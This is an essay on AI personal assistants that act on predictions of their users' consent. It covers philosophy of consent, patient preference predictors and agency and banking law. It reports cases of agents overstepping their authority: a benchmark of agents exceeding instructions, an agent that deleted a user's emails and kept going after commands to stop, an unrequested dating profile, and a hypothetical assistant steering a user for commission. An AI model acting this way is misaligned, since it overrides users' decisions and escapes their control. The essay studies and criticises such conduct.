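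If it then records each of these purchases as the user's choice, its estimate will reach 80/81, or 98.8%, after 40 more. The largest loss it will risk without asking will rise from 20.5 to 40.5, even though the user will have told it nothing new, because half of its evidence will be its own guesses.

An assistant that stops asking no longer learns when the user has changed their mind. If it also records its guesses as the user's choices, it grows more confident in its predictions anyway. A user who finds that the assistant has bought an unwanted ticket will probably complain, which corrects the record. But if the assistant declines an invitation the user would have accepted, and the user never sees it, the mistake goes uncorrected.

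The General User Model shows how such an error might spread. It combined two moderately confident statements about ice cream recipes into one with full confidence. Combining them is reasonable if both came from observing the user, but if one came from something the assistant did on its own initiative, the system would be counting its own prediction as additional evidence about the user.

The assistant can avoid false records by labeling each record as the user's words, the user's action, or its own guess, and leaving the guesses out of the estimate. To detect changes of mind, it can sometimes ask even when it is confident of the answer. Asking about one ticket in twenty would cost only 0.025 per ticket on average.

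Experiments have not yet shown how often this happens in assistants that people use for months. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Some tasks in its benchmark test whether an agent acts on an expired instruction in its memory, or on information from another session that only looks relevant. But each run is limited to five minutes, which gives an agent little time to accumulate errors of its own.

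### Agents that overstep

The benchmark as a whole tests whether agents stay within their instructions. Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and which actions go too far. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, so the post falsely appears to be the user's own.

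The team ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%).

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, and 118 of the 286 tasks include a malicious instruction or a forged permission. They therefore go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Everyday rates may be much lower. But the judges looked only for actions listed in advance, so they may have missed other oversteps.

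The overall rate combines different kinds of failure. Overstepping on a vague or ambiguous instruction suggests the agent predicted poorly what the user wanted. Overstepping after a long document pushed an important detail out of view suggests the agent lost track of an instruction. Taking a forbidden shortcut when the permitted method was merely slower looks more like disregard. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with a hidden malicious instruction, so malicious instructions weren't the main problem.

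Agents also didn't seem to be more careful where a mistake would do more damage, as an assistant following the off-switch game model would be. In matched tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The agents could have asked a simulated user, which was available throughout and would refuse any forbidden action they proposed. They consulted it before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. Unlike the simulated user, real users also get tired and approve things they shouldn't.

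The case of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, is easier to classify. Her OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails without waiting for her approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises earlier material because the model has run out of room for it. Yue said her instruction disappeared in the process.

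The agent went against Yue's wishes mainly because it had lost her instruction. She had stated exactly what she wanted, so the agent had no need to predict it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes a reply in which the agent told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which would mean that it disregarded the instruction rather than lost it. But the reply is weak evidence, because Yue's question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and language models readily agree with accusations.

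The agent's next actions look more like disregard. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry, the agent continued despite commands to stop, and the loss of an earlier message doesn't explain why the new ones had no effect. It isn't clear whether the model had received them before its next deletions. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

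A better user model would not have helped with either failure. The agent told Yue afterwards that it had saved her instruction in its memory as a hard rule. That should protect the rule from the next compaction, but the agent still has to follow it. Read-only access to her email would have prevented the agent from deleting anything, even after it forgot the instruction.

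## Whether a predicted yes is consent

An assistant that predicts its user well may learn little from asking, but the user's answer also gives permission. Suppose Nora is away for the weekend and her friend Sam wants to sleep at her flat. Without her permission Sam would be a trespasser, and with it Sam is a guest. Nora's assistant controls the electronic lock and could send Sam the code on any of these grounds:

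| Kind of consent | What happens | What Nora has done |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The assistant asks, and Nora replies that Sam can stay on Saturday | Agreed to this stay |
| Standing | In January, Nora told the assistant that Sam may use the flat whenever she is away | Agreed to all such stays in advance |
| Tacit | Nora has agreed that the assistant may go ahead with any plan in its morning message unless she objects by noon. She reads about Sam's stay and doesn't object | Kept silent where silence counts as agreement |
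| Hypothetical | Nobody asks Nora, but she would have said yes | Nothing |
| Predicted | Nobody asks Nora, but the assistant puts the chance that she would say yes at 97% | Nothing |

Standing and tacit consent are forms of actual consent, because Nora has done something that counts as agreeing. Silence counts only if both parties understand that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and doesn't protest. If Nora had never agreed to the noon rule, her silence wouldn't count as consent.

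Hypothetical consent is what Nora would say if someone asked her. Predicted consent is the assistant's belief about what she would say, so it can be mistaken. The medical term "presumed consent" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean either that a patient has presumably agreed or that the patient presumably would have. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call the first meaning a fiction when no convention treats silence as agreement. An assistant that logs its prediction as "approved by user" likewise records an agreement the user never gave.

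### Why a perfect forecast is still not consent

Suppose the assistant's forecasts about Nora are always right. There is still an argument that they can't replace her consent, which Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses in general terms. Applied to Nora, it runs:

1. Nora's consent makes Sam's stay permissible because she has the power to decide who enters her flat.
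2. A power of this kind has its effect only when the person who holds it uses it.
3. A forecast that Nora would use her power is not a use of it.
4. The forecast therefore doesn't make Sam's stay permissible in the way her consent would.

On this view, a prediction that the user would say yes does not give the assistant permission, because the user has not actually agreed. The argument does not depend on the prediction's accuracy, so raising it from 97% to 100% makes no difference.

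Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Imagine two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. One would accept it, and the other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, and they would benefit equally, yet there seems to be more reason not to treat the second.

One could reply that the patients' reasons determine whether treatment is justified, and that what they would have said adds nothing. Likewise, if Nora would agree because she is fond of Sam and the flat is empty, those facts might justify the stay by themselves. Enoch answers that the particular reasons often don't matter. A patient might accept a transfusion out of fear of death, love of family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and a doctor who knows that the patient would accept it may not need to know why.

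Enoch explains why hypothetical consent matters in some cases and not in others by separating two concerns that are both called autonomy. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits their own deep commitments, and sovereignty means that the person has the last say over certain matters. In Enoch's example, a daughter who worries about her father's health won't pass him the salt. Eating less salt threatens none of his deep commitments, but what he puts on his dinner is his decision. Hypothetical consent can satisfy the concern for nonalienation, which is about whether the result suits the person, but not the concern for sovereignty, which is about who decides.

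A good forecast can therefore keep an assistant from doing things that are foreign to Nora, but it can't give her the last say. How much this matters depends on the decision. Few people would object if a stranger gently woke them without permission at the last stop of a train, an example that Enoch credits to Tom Dougherty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the need for full informed consent grows with the risk, the privacy of what is at stake, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest. Moving a reminder to a more convenient hour is about as minor as waking the passenger, but giving someone the code to Nora's front door puts her privacy and security at risk, so her actual consent matters much more.

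### Permission to act on forecasts

Nora could avoid the problem by telling her assistant, "If you're confident I'd agree, don't ask." She would then have made the decision herself, and the assistant's prediction would only determine which cases her decision covers.

There are good reasons to let her do this. People get help partly to be spared decisions, and an assistant that asks about everything leaves them with most of the work. Consent is also a right, not a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some argue that if its purpose is to protect autonomy, people should be free to waive it. Similarly, US regulations have since 2018 let people who give blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. Ignoring Nora's instruction would overrule a decision she actually made, out of respect for decisions she doesn't want to make. Constant questions wouldn't necessarily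 protect her either, since people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them.

Researchers have proposed automating consent to research. *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) describes a system by Hutton and Henderson that collected participants' decisions about sharing their data. If a participant's choices fit the usual pattern, the system made further decisions automatically; otherwise, it kept asking. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a similar approach for assistants, which would ask only when they depart from what they expect the user to want. It does not specify how large a departure should trigger a question.

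This defence of acting on forecasts seems right to me in principle for many errands, but the permission comes from Nora's instruction, not the forecast.

The assistant can't replace the instruction with a prediction that she would give it, because it would need authority to act on that prediction too. The instruction's wording also matters when a prediction is wrong, because "act when you're confident I'd agree" covers an honest mistake and "act when I'd agree" doesn't.

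Nora also needs a rough idea of what she is authorising, including how often the forecasts are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually discourage patients from giving a doctor general consent to whatever seems appropriate, but a waiver the patient can take back at any time is easier to accept. A sensible instruction from Nora would likewise name the kinds of decision it covers and be easy to cancel.

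### Resentment, second thoughts and cultivated wishes

Some people would say yes if asked but would resent not being asked. Enoch takes an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without permission. Borrowing the book would be a mistake even though you correctly predicted that the colleague would say yes.

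If Nora feels this way about her flat, the assistant has to predict both whether she would agree and whether she would mind not having the choice. Katie Jacobs Stanton cut off her assistant's access over an email whose content was harmless. A better user model would help with Nora by showing the assistant that it should ask her. Advance permission deals with the problem more directly, because someone who wants to hear about each request can refuse that permission.

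Now suppose Nora has let Sam stay five times, but on Friday they quarrel in a pub. The assistant doesn't know about the quarrel and still predicts a yes. If Nora had given standing consent, she would know she had consent to withdraw, and it would be fair to expect her to tell the assistant. When the assistant only predicts her consent, she may not know that Sam has asked, so she has no chance to object.

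Whether people can take back their consent depends on what they agreed to. Someone who signs a contract to sell a car generally can't, while a patient can refuse an invasive treatment even after agreeing to it several times. Sam's stay seems closer to the treatment, at least until Sam has made plans that depend on it. A withdrawal also has to reach everyone who relied on the original yes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that another agent may keep acting on the withdrawn consent, and that others may already have stored the user's data.

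If Nora does say no, the assistant can't use its prediction that she would agree on reflection as grounds for overruling her. Enoch imagines a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is deliberate. Other people can argue with her. They might even change the score out of loyalty to her deeper aims, but they couldn't then claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

The hardest case is an assistant that has shaped the wish it predicts. Suppose its provider earns a commission on short-term lets. For weeks the assistant mentions Nora's rising bills and the neighbours who rent out their flats. It then correctly predicts that she would agree to let her own flat to a stranger. Because she would agree partly as a result of what the assistant said, the accuracy of its prediction is poor evidence that letting the flat suits her.

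Asking Nora doesn't entirely solve this, because manipulation can also undermine an actual yes. Philosophers disagree about how much manipulation that takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the mild case of a doctor who begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news. Advance permission may make things worse if it lets the assistant act on wishes it has cultivated. Nora could withhold that permission for decisions the provider profits from, and the assistant could compare its prediction with what she said before it first raised the subject.

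Users may not notice that an assistant is steering them, particularly if it seems to understand them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then judge an AI's attempts to describe their values and answer as they would. By the end, thirteen were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the AI's predictions matched participants' answers to a values questionnaire only moderately well, and it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motives, adds that AI often presents subjective judgements in an authoritative tone.

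### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors and families regularly act on predictions of what someone would have wanted. In many countries, when an adult loses the capacity to decide about treatment, a relative or other surrogate decides under a rule called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides the rule into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is the right decision. Patients can leave written instructions in an advance directive, but most don't, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

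Researchers test surrogates by describing a situation such as a coma after a stroke, asking patients what treatment they would want, and separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* summarises an analysis of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly help. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median accuracy of 71%, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did considerably better.

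As with survey answers, these percentages can look impressive when most people want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, large surveys would record people's characteristics, such as age and religion, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics object that this treats the patient as a member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes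 this as a worry about autonomy, because the decision should reflect the patient's own values.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds with a version called the P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. The paper describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on demographics might find that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 might find signs in her own writing that she would accept it. The P4 would also estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family to take part in the decision.

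Nobody has yet fully tested a P4 of this kind. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point to a similar prototype, built with other machine-learning methods, that was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is about as accurate as a relative. They also suggest that a P4 might reach about the 85% reported in the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, but that figure is relative to how consistently people gave the same answers when retested, so it isn't comparable with the surrogates' 68%.

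### Objections to the P4

Some critics argue that a P4 can't respect patients' autonomy because it doesn't understand their reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative may know, without knowing why, that a patient wouldn't want treatment in a long coma, and that this knowledge is still useful. A P4 could also show people evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live in a certain state, and they could judge how much weight it deserves.

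Others doubt the data, because people often present a flattering version of themselves on social media, and a patient might not want anyone to infer a life-or-death preference from their posts. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss end-of-life care in person. They would let patients exclude particular sources or refuse a P4 altogether. These opt-outs meet the objection for patients who make their wishes known in time, but not for those who never heard of the system.

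A confident prediction might also put pressure on the family. A daughter who disagrees with a P4's prediction may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues want the use of a P4 to be optional in most cases, and people to remain responsible for the decision. Surrogates seem to want this too. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

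Promoting advance directives might be simpler than predicting what patients want, though Earp and colleagues point out that decades of campaigns to do so have had limited success. They welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft a directive while the person is still well enough to correct and approve it. This seems the best use of such a predictor, because it turns a forecast into the patient's own decision. A personal assistant can do the same whenever it drafts a standing instruction for its user to edit.

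### Why incapacity makes a difference

The P4 is meant for cases where nobody can ask the patient and somebody has to decide. The woman's doctors must either continue feeding her or stop, and waiting means continuing. The alternative to a prediction is the guesses of her husband and parents, so a prediction can be worth using even if it is often wrong. When a user can answer a message, the alternative is the user's own answer.

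The aim is different as well. Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient merely because the patient would have refused it out of a terror of needles. In Enoch's terms, the aim is nonalienation. Sovereignty matters less while the patient is unable to exercise it.

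If the same patient is awake and competent and refuses the needle, the refusal normally stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that patients will one day refuse treatments that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. The law currently protects such refusals, and most people think it should. An argument for the P4 therefore does not support an assistant acting on its forecast when it could text its user and ask.

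If a pipe bursts in Nora's flat while she is on a long flight, the assistant can't ask her whether to let a plumber in, and waiting would do serious damage. This resembles emergency medical treatment, and it would be reasonable for the assistant to act on a prediction that she would agree. But the exception shouldn't apply when the assistant could have asked her earlier. If it had all week to ask about Sam and waited until her plane took off, it can't use her being unreachable to justify deciding for her.

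### Jack Luo's dating profile

*Hot bots* (2026), a February AFP report carried by The Star, describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California who set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. Without Luo expecting it, the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents flirt on behalf of their users, and began to screen potential dates.

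The profile described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you mentioned a problem, then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. He told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

Luo did actually consent to something, and "other platforms" could literally include a dating site, but a person who says this while trying out a new tool probably doesn't mean to authorise a search for a partner. The report doesn't establish whether the agent predicted that he would like the idea or simply followed a loose instruction. Even a correct prediction that he wanted a relationship would not have shown that he wanted to find one through MoltMatch, or that he wanted to start then.

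Both of Enoch's concerns apply here. Luo didn't recognise himself in the profile, which is a failure of nonalienation that a better user model might have prevented. He also had no say in whether to present himself to possible partners, and a more flattering or more accurate profile would not have changed that. Most people care a great deal about making their own decisions about romance. The agent could have shown him a draft in a single message before publishing the profile.

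AFP also found that one of the site's most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account. Unlike Luo, who had at least given an agent an instruction, Chong hadn't agreed to anything.

### Consent to being modelled

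An assistant needs a model of a person before it can predict their consent, and making that model also raises a question of consent. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses the ethics of AI that acts like a particular person. Yun and colleagues describe mimetic models as systems trained on someone's data to simulate how that person would behave in new situations. Such a model can save its subject a lot of work, for instance by drafting messages in their voice.

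The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial digital recreation of a real person. In *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024), they propose minimum conditions for making and using one. The person should give informed consent, the duplicate should do some good, and those who deal with it should know what it is. Its makers should limit the risk of harm, and the situation shouldn't call for the real person's presence. Luo's profile was fairly open about what it was, since MoltMatch is openly a site for agents. It fell short on consent, and a first approach to a possible partner may well call for the real person's presence.

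A user who lets an assistant read their emails to sort them has not obviously consented to being imitated, and may not realise that the same emails would let the assistant write as them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent traditionally assumes a specific purpose, foreseeable consequences and the possibility of reversal, and that generative AI makes all three harder to satisfy because it can produce endless new material from someone's data. A promise not to train on that data doesn't solve the problem, because the system that imitated Wellyanto worked without such training.

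Some users may also dislike the model even if the assistant never acts on it. *Behavior Latticing* warns that people may feel uncomfortable about how much a system can infer about them, especially when its conclusions sound critical. A user might enjoy a well-timed suggestion but dislike the statement it was based on, such as that they put off difficult conversations with their father. If an assistant showed users these statements before relying on them, users would better understand what they had agreed to.

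How far a user can withdraw depends on how the developer built the system. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed the processed messages and the search index at the end of their study, and the version of the language model they used is no longer current, so nobody can run the same imitation again. Providers should ask for separate permission before training a shared model on a user's data, because that is the hardest part of the agreement for the user to undo.

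Earp and colleagues list four options for a patient who never agreed to a P4 and can no longer consent: a relative could consent, the developers could use only public information, they could go ahead anyway, or they could do without a P4. They don't choose between these, though they ask that hospitals follow existing law at first. A relative who permits a search of the patient's private messages may be protecting the patient's wishes about treatment while overriding their wishes about privacy.

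### The people at the other end of the messages

A message archive always involves other people. Wellyanto and colleagues count 2,949 people in theirs who had not explicitly consented, including friends, coworkers and former partners. Some had since died. The team replaced names with codes, which partly protects correspondents but makes it harder for a system to recall useful information. A description of an unusual illness or a family quarrel can still identify a friend.

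The issue drew public attention in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that critics were mainly concerned about the other person in each conversation, who gets no notice and can't opt out. They appeal to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A friend who confides in Nora by text accepts that Nora will read and remember the message, but may not accept its transfer to a company with its own rules on storage and training.

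An agent that shares material may need consent from people other than its user. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of an agent that posts a picture of its user with her friends. The user can consent only for herself, so even if the agent predicts perfectly that she would agree to the post, it still needs her friends' consent.

Requiring everyone's consent before an assistant could search a user's messages would go too far. Each correspondent could veto help with the user's own correspondence, and many people in a ten-year archive would be impossible to reach. Having an assistant look up the restaurant a friend recommended is also much like scrolling back to find it. Building a model of the friend is different, because an archive with both sides of a conversation contains material for imitating the friend as well as the user, and the friend never asked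 for an assistant.

A developer can limit this by learning style and preferences only from the user's own messages and using other people's replies only as context. The dating platforms in Wellyanto's archive exported only the author's side, so a one-sided record can still be useful. But the user's messages also contain other people's secrets, and a system that retrieves those messages can reveal the secrets to someone new.

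Wellyanto and colleagues would put the controls in the messaging platforms, which could notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later. They regard notice as the minimum and leave open whether access should require the other person's agreement. But a platform can't enforce a refusal against the August plugin, which reads a copy of the messages stored on the user's own computer.

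## Who answers for an act done in the user's name

When an assistant acts on a wrong guess, someone has to bear the cost. Suppose Nora tells her assistant to find a shirt for less than $30, and it buys one. She doesn't want the shirt, but the shop has already shipped it and her bank has paid. Vogel (2026) reports a similar case in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name*. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee.

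Under the law of agency, one person (the principal) can owe money or goods because of what another (the agent) arranged on their behalf. Courts have long dealt with agents who exceed their instructions.

### If a person had bought the shirt

Suppose a human helper named Tom bought the shirt for Nora. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, gives three grounds on which Nora might owe the shop.

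Tom has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Nora has said or done, that she wants him to buy the shirt. By saying "Find me a shirt", Nora asked only for a search, so he probably lacks that authority. But if she has used the same words a dozen times and paid happily whenever Tom bought something, he could reasonably take them as a request to buy. If she had added "but do not buy it", as in Luitel's version of the case, that history wouldn't help him. Tom can therefore rely to some extent on predicting what Nora wants, but the prediction has to rest on what she has conveyed to him, so a private hunch that she would love the shirt isn't enough.

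Apparent authority protects the shop. It exists if the shop reasonably believes that Tom may buy for Nora and this belief comes from something Nora did. If she had introduced Tom to the shop as her buyer and later told him privately to stop, she would still have to pay. Tom can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to act for her.

Ratification is approval after the fact. If Nora knows what happened and wears the shirt anyway, the purchase binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. She can't keep the shirt and refuse to pay, because she has to ratify the whole transaction or none of it.

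If none of these grounds applies, Nora owes the shop nothing. The shop can claim its losses from Tom, who implied that he had authority. If Nora has to pay only because of apparent authority, she can recover the money from Tom.

### If the buyer is software

The *Restatement* requires an agent to be a person. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways.

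The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, follows the same approach. It defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means used to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows about it. An electronic order is attributable to Nora if it was her act, and the shop can prove this in any way, including by showing how well its security procedure works. Under the official comments, what a person's electronic agent does counts as that person's own act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made through electronic agents if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

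The shop therefore has a good argument that the order is Nora's because she used a tool that placed it. Her exact words matter less than they did with Tom, because a tool doesn't need a reasonable belief about what she wants. Nora could reply that the assistant is the provider's tool, since it runs on the provider's servers and she never chose to go to the checkout. The 1999 act's drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset limits, but they foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition.

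The act also sometimes lets a person cancel a transaction after making a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for instance typing 11 instead of 1 with no chance to correct it. This rule fits Nora's case poorly because her own assistant made the mistake, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on her contract with the shop.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, explains why the old rules work badly for AI assistants. Tom has reasons to follow instructions, because he could lose his savings or his reputation, but software has neither. It is also hard to identify a single principal, because the companies that train, host and adapt the model all influence what it does. The paper considers treating the assistant as a subagent of its provider, but a subagent must be personally liable to the user and put the user's interests ahead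 of the provider's, and an AI system can't reliably do either. The paper concludes that the only plausible agent is the provider, with full responsibility for what its system does. In practice, providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can recover.

The paper finds no agency relationship when a coding tool such as Cursor updates a user's blog, because the tool acts under the user's name, not its own. An assistant that impersonates its user is in much the same position.

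### If the assistant also confirms the order

Now suppose the shop emails Nora to ask whether she placed the order, and the assistant replies "yep, all good" in her usual style.

The reply doesn't give the assistant actual authority, since Nora has still asked only for a search. Apparent authority doesn't fit well either, because the shop believes that Nora herself is writing, not someone acting for her. The shop might argue instead that she carelessly created this impression by giving the assistant access to her inbox, and that she should pay because the shop relied on that impression. This argument, called estoppel, can succeed even if the assistant had no authority. But a court may hesitate to call her careless for using a popular product as its provider intends.

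Only Nora can ratify the purchase, so the assistant's reply is not ratification, though it looks like it. If it were, an agent could exceed its instructions and then approve its own mistake. If Nora later reads the exchange and keeps the shirt, her conduct may ratify the purchase.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, both the original order and the reply are attributable to Nora if the assistant counts as her tool. If a court decides that it doesn't, the shop could still offer the reply as evidence that Nora acted herself. That evidence would be weak, because the assistant can also write from her inbox.

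### What banks have put in their terms

A contract can settle some of what agency law leaves unclear, and several American banks changed theirs in autumn 2026. In October, Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) relayed an Axios story in which sources at several banks said agents had acted independently of users' instructions. Many banks can't tell whether a user directed what an agent did, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). The sources are anonymous, and the extract gives no figures for accounts or losses.

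"Unauthorised" can be misleading here, because the customer may have given access to an agent that the bank hadn't authorised. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an Axios reporter explains that in many cases customers had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms. Other agents seem to have exceeded their instructions, such as one Vogel mentions that called a bank to file a complaint without permission.

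Citi doesn't allow third-party AI agents to log in to customer accounts, and Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America is keeping its limits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

In November, Citi added a section on third-party agents to its online user agreement. If customers give such an agent their login, Citi will treat everything it does as authorised by them, even if it acts against their instructions. Citi will also treat as authorised the actions of anyone who obtains the login because it leaked after the customer shared it with the agent. Citi accepts no duty to investigate. The definition of an AI agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous" action, so the section could cover ordinary programs. Citi's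 own AI tools are exempt.

Citi warns customers not to give an agent access to their accounts, but if they do, it treats the agent's payments as the customer's own. Under these terms, Nora would have to pay for the shirt even if she had written "do not buy it".

PNC made a similar change on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies the month before. The banks told TechCrunch that they wouldn't reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even if the transactions were mistakes.

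### What American payment law allows

A bank's terms can't take away consumers' protections under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because the act invalidates any agreement to waive them. The act covers most electronic payments from personal bank accounts, although most wire transfers fall under less protective rules. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, a customer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it generally loses at most $50. Customers who report later can lose up to $500, and those who don't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of receiving a statement can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

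This protection has a large exception for transactions by people you have trusted with access. *AI in banking*, from the banking software vendor Backbase, gives the example of a friend who borrows your card to buy a sandwich and buys a Tesla instead. The bank doesn't have to refund you. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the act, you are fully liable for what such a person does until you tell the bank that they no longer have permission.

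The act doesn't mention AI agents, but Nora would probably lose on either reading. If the assistant is her tool, she made the payment herself. If the assistant's provider counts as the person who made the payment, she gave the provider access. Her best protection is to notify the bank as soon as she discovers the problem, which should at least help with later payments.

A leaked password is different because Nora gave her login to the provider, not to the thief who stole it, so the thief's payments look unauthorised in the ordinary sense. The act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, but under Citi's agreement the bank's own records are conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary". Where the act applies, this clause and the one on leaked logins seem open to challenge. The terms on agents are weeks old, so courts have had little time to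 consider them.

If Nora paid by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit, so whether the limit applies again depends on agency law. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit didn't apply because the cardholder had voluntarily let him use the card. A court that treated an assistant like the associate could also decline to apply the limit.

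### What European payment law requires

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If Nora denies consenting, her bank has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated and recorded, and the record alone isn't necessarily enough to prove she authorised it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose up to €50 after a theft, or the full amount if they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving a password to an assistant is grossly negligent, though that would depend on the circumstances. EU institutions agreed on replacement rules in November 2025, but the directive still governs payments because the new rules have a long transition period.

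The directive also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must provide at least two of three independent kinds of evidence, which are something they know, something they have and something they are. A password and a fingerprint would qualify. The resulting code must be tied to the amount and the recipient. The email from Nora's shop wouldn't meet this standard. American regulators recommend using several factors where the risk justifies it, but no general federal rule requires them for every consumer payment.

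European banks may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30, within limits on the number of consecutive payments or their total value. If the bank doesn't require it and the payment proves to be unauthorised, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that skips authentication to make small purchases easier for assistants therefore takes on more of the risk.

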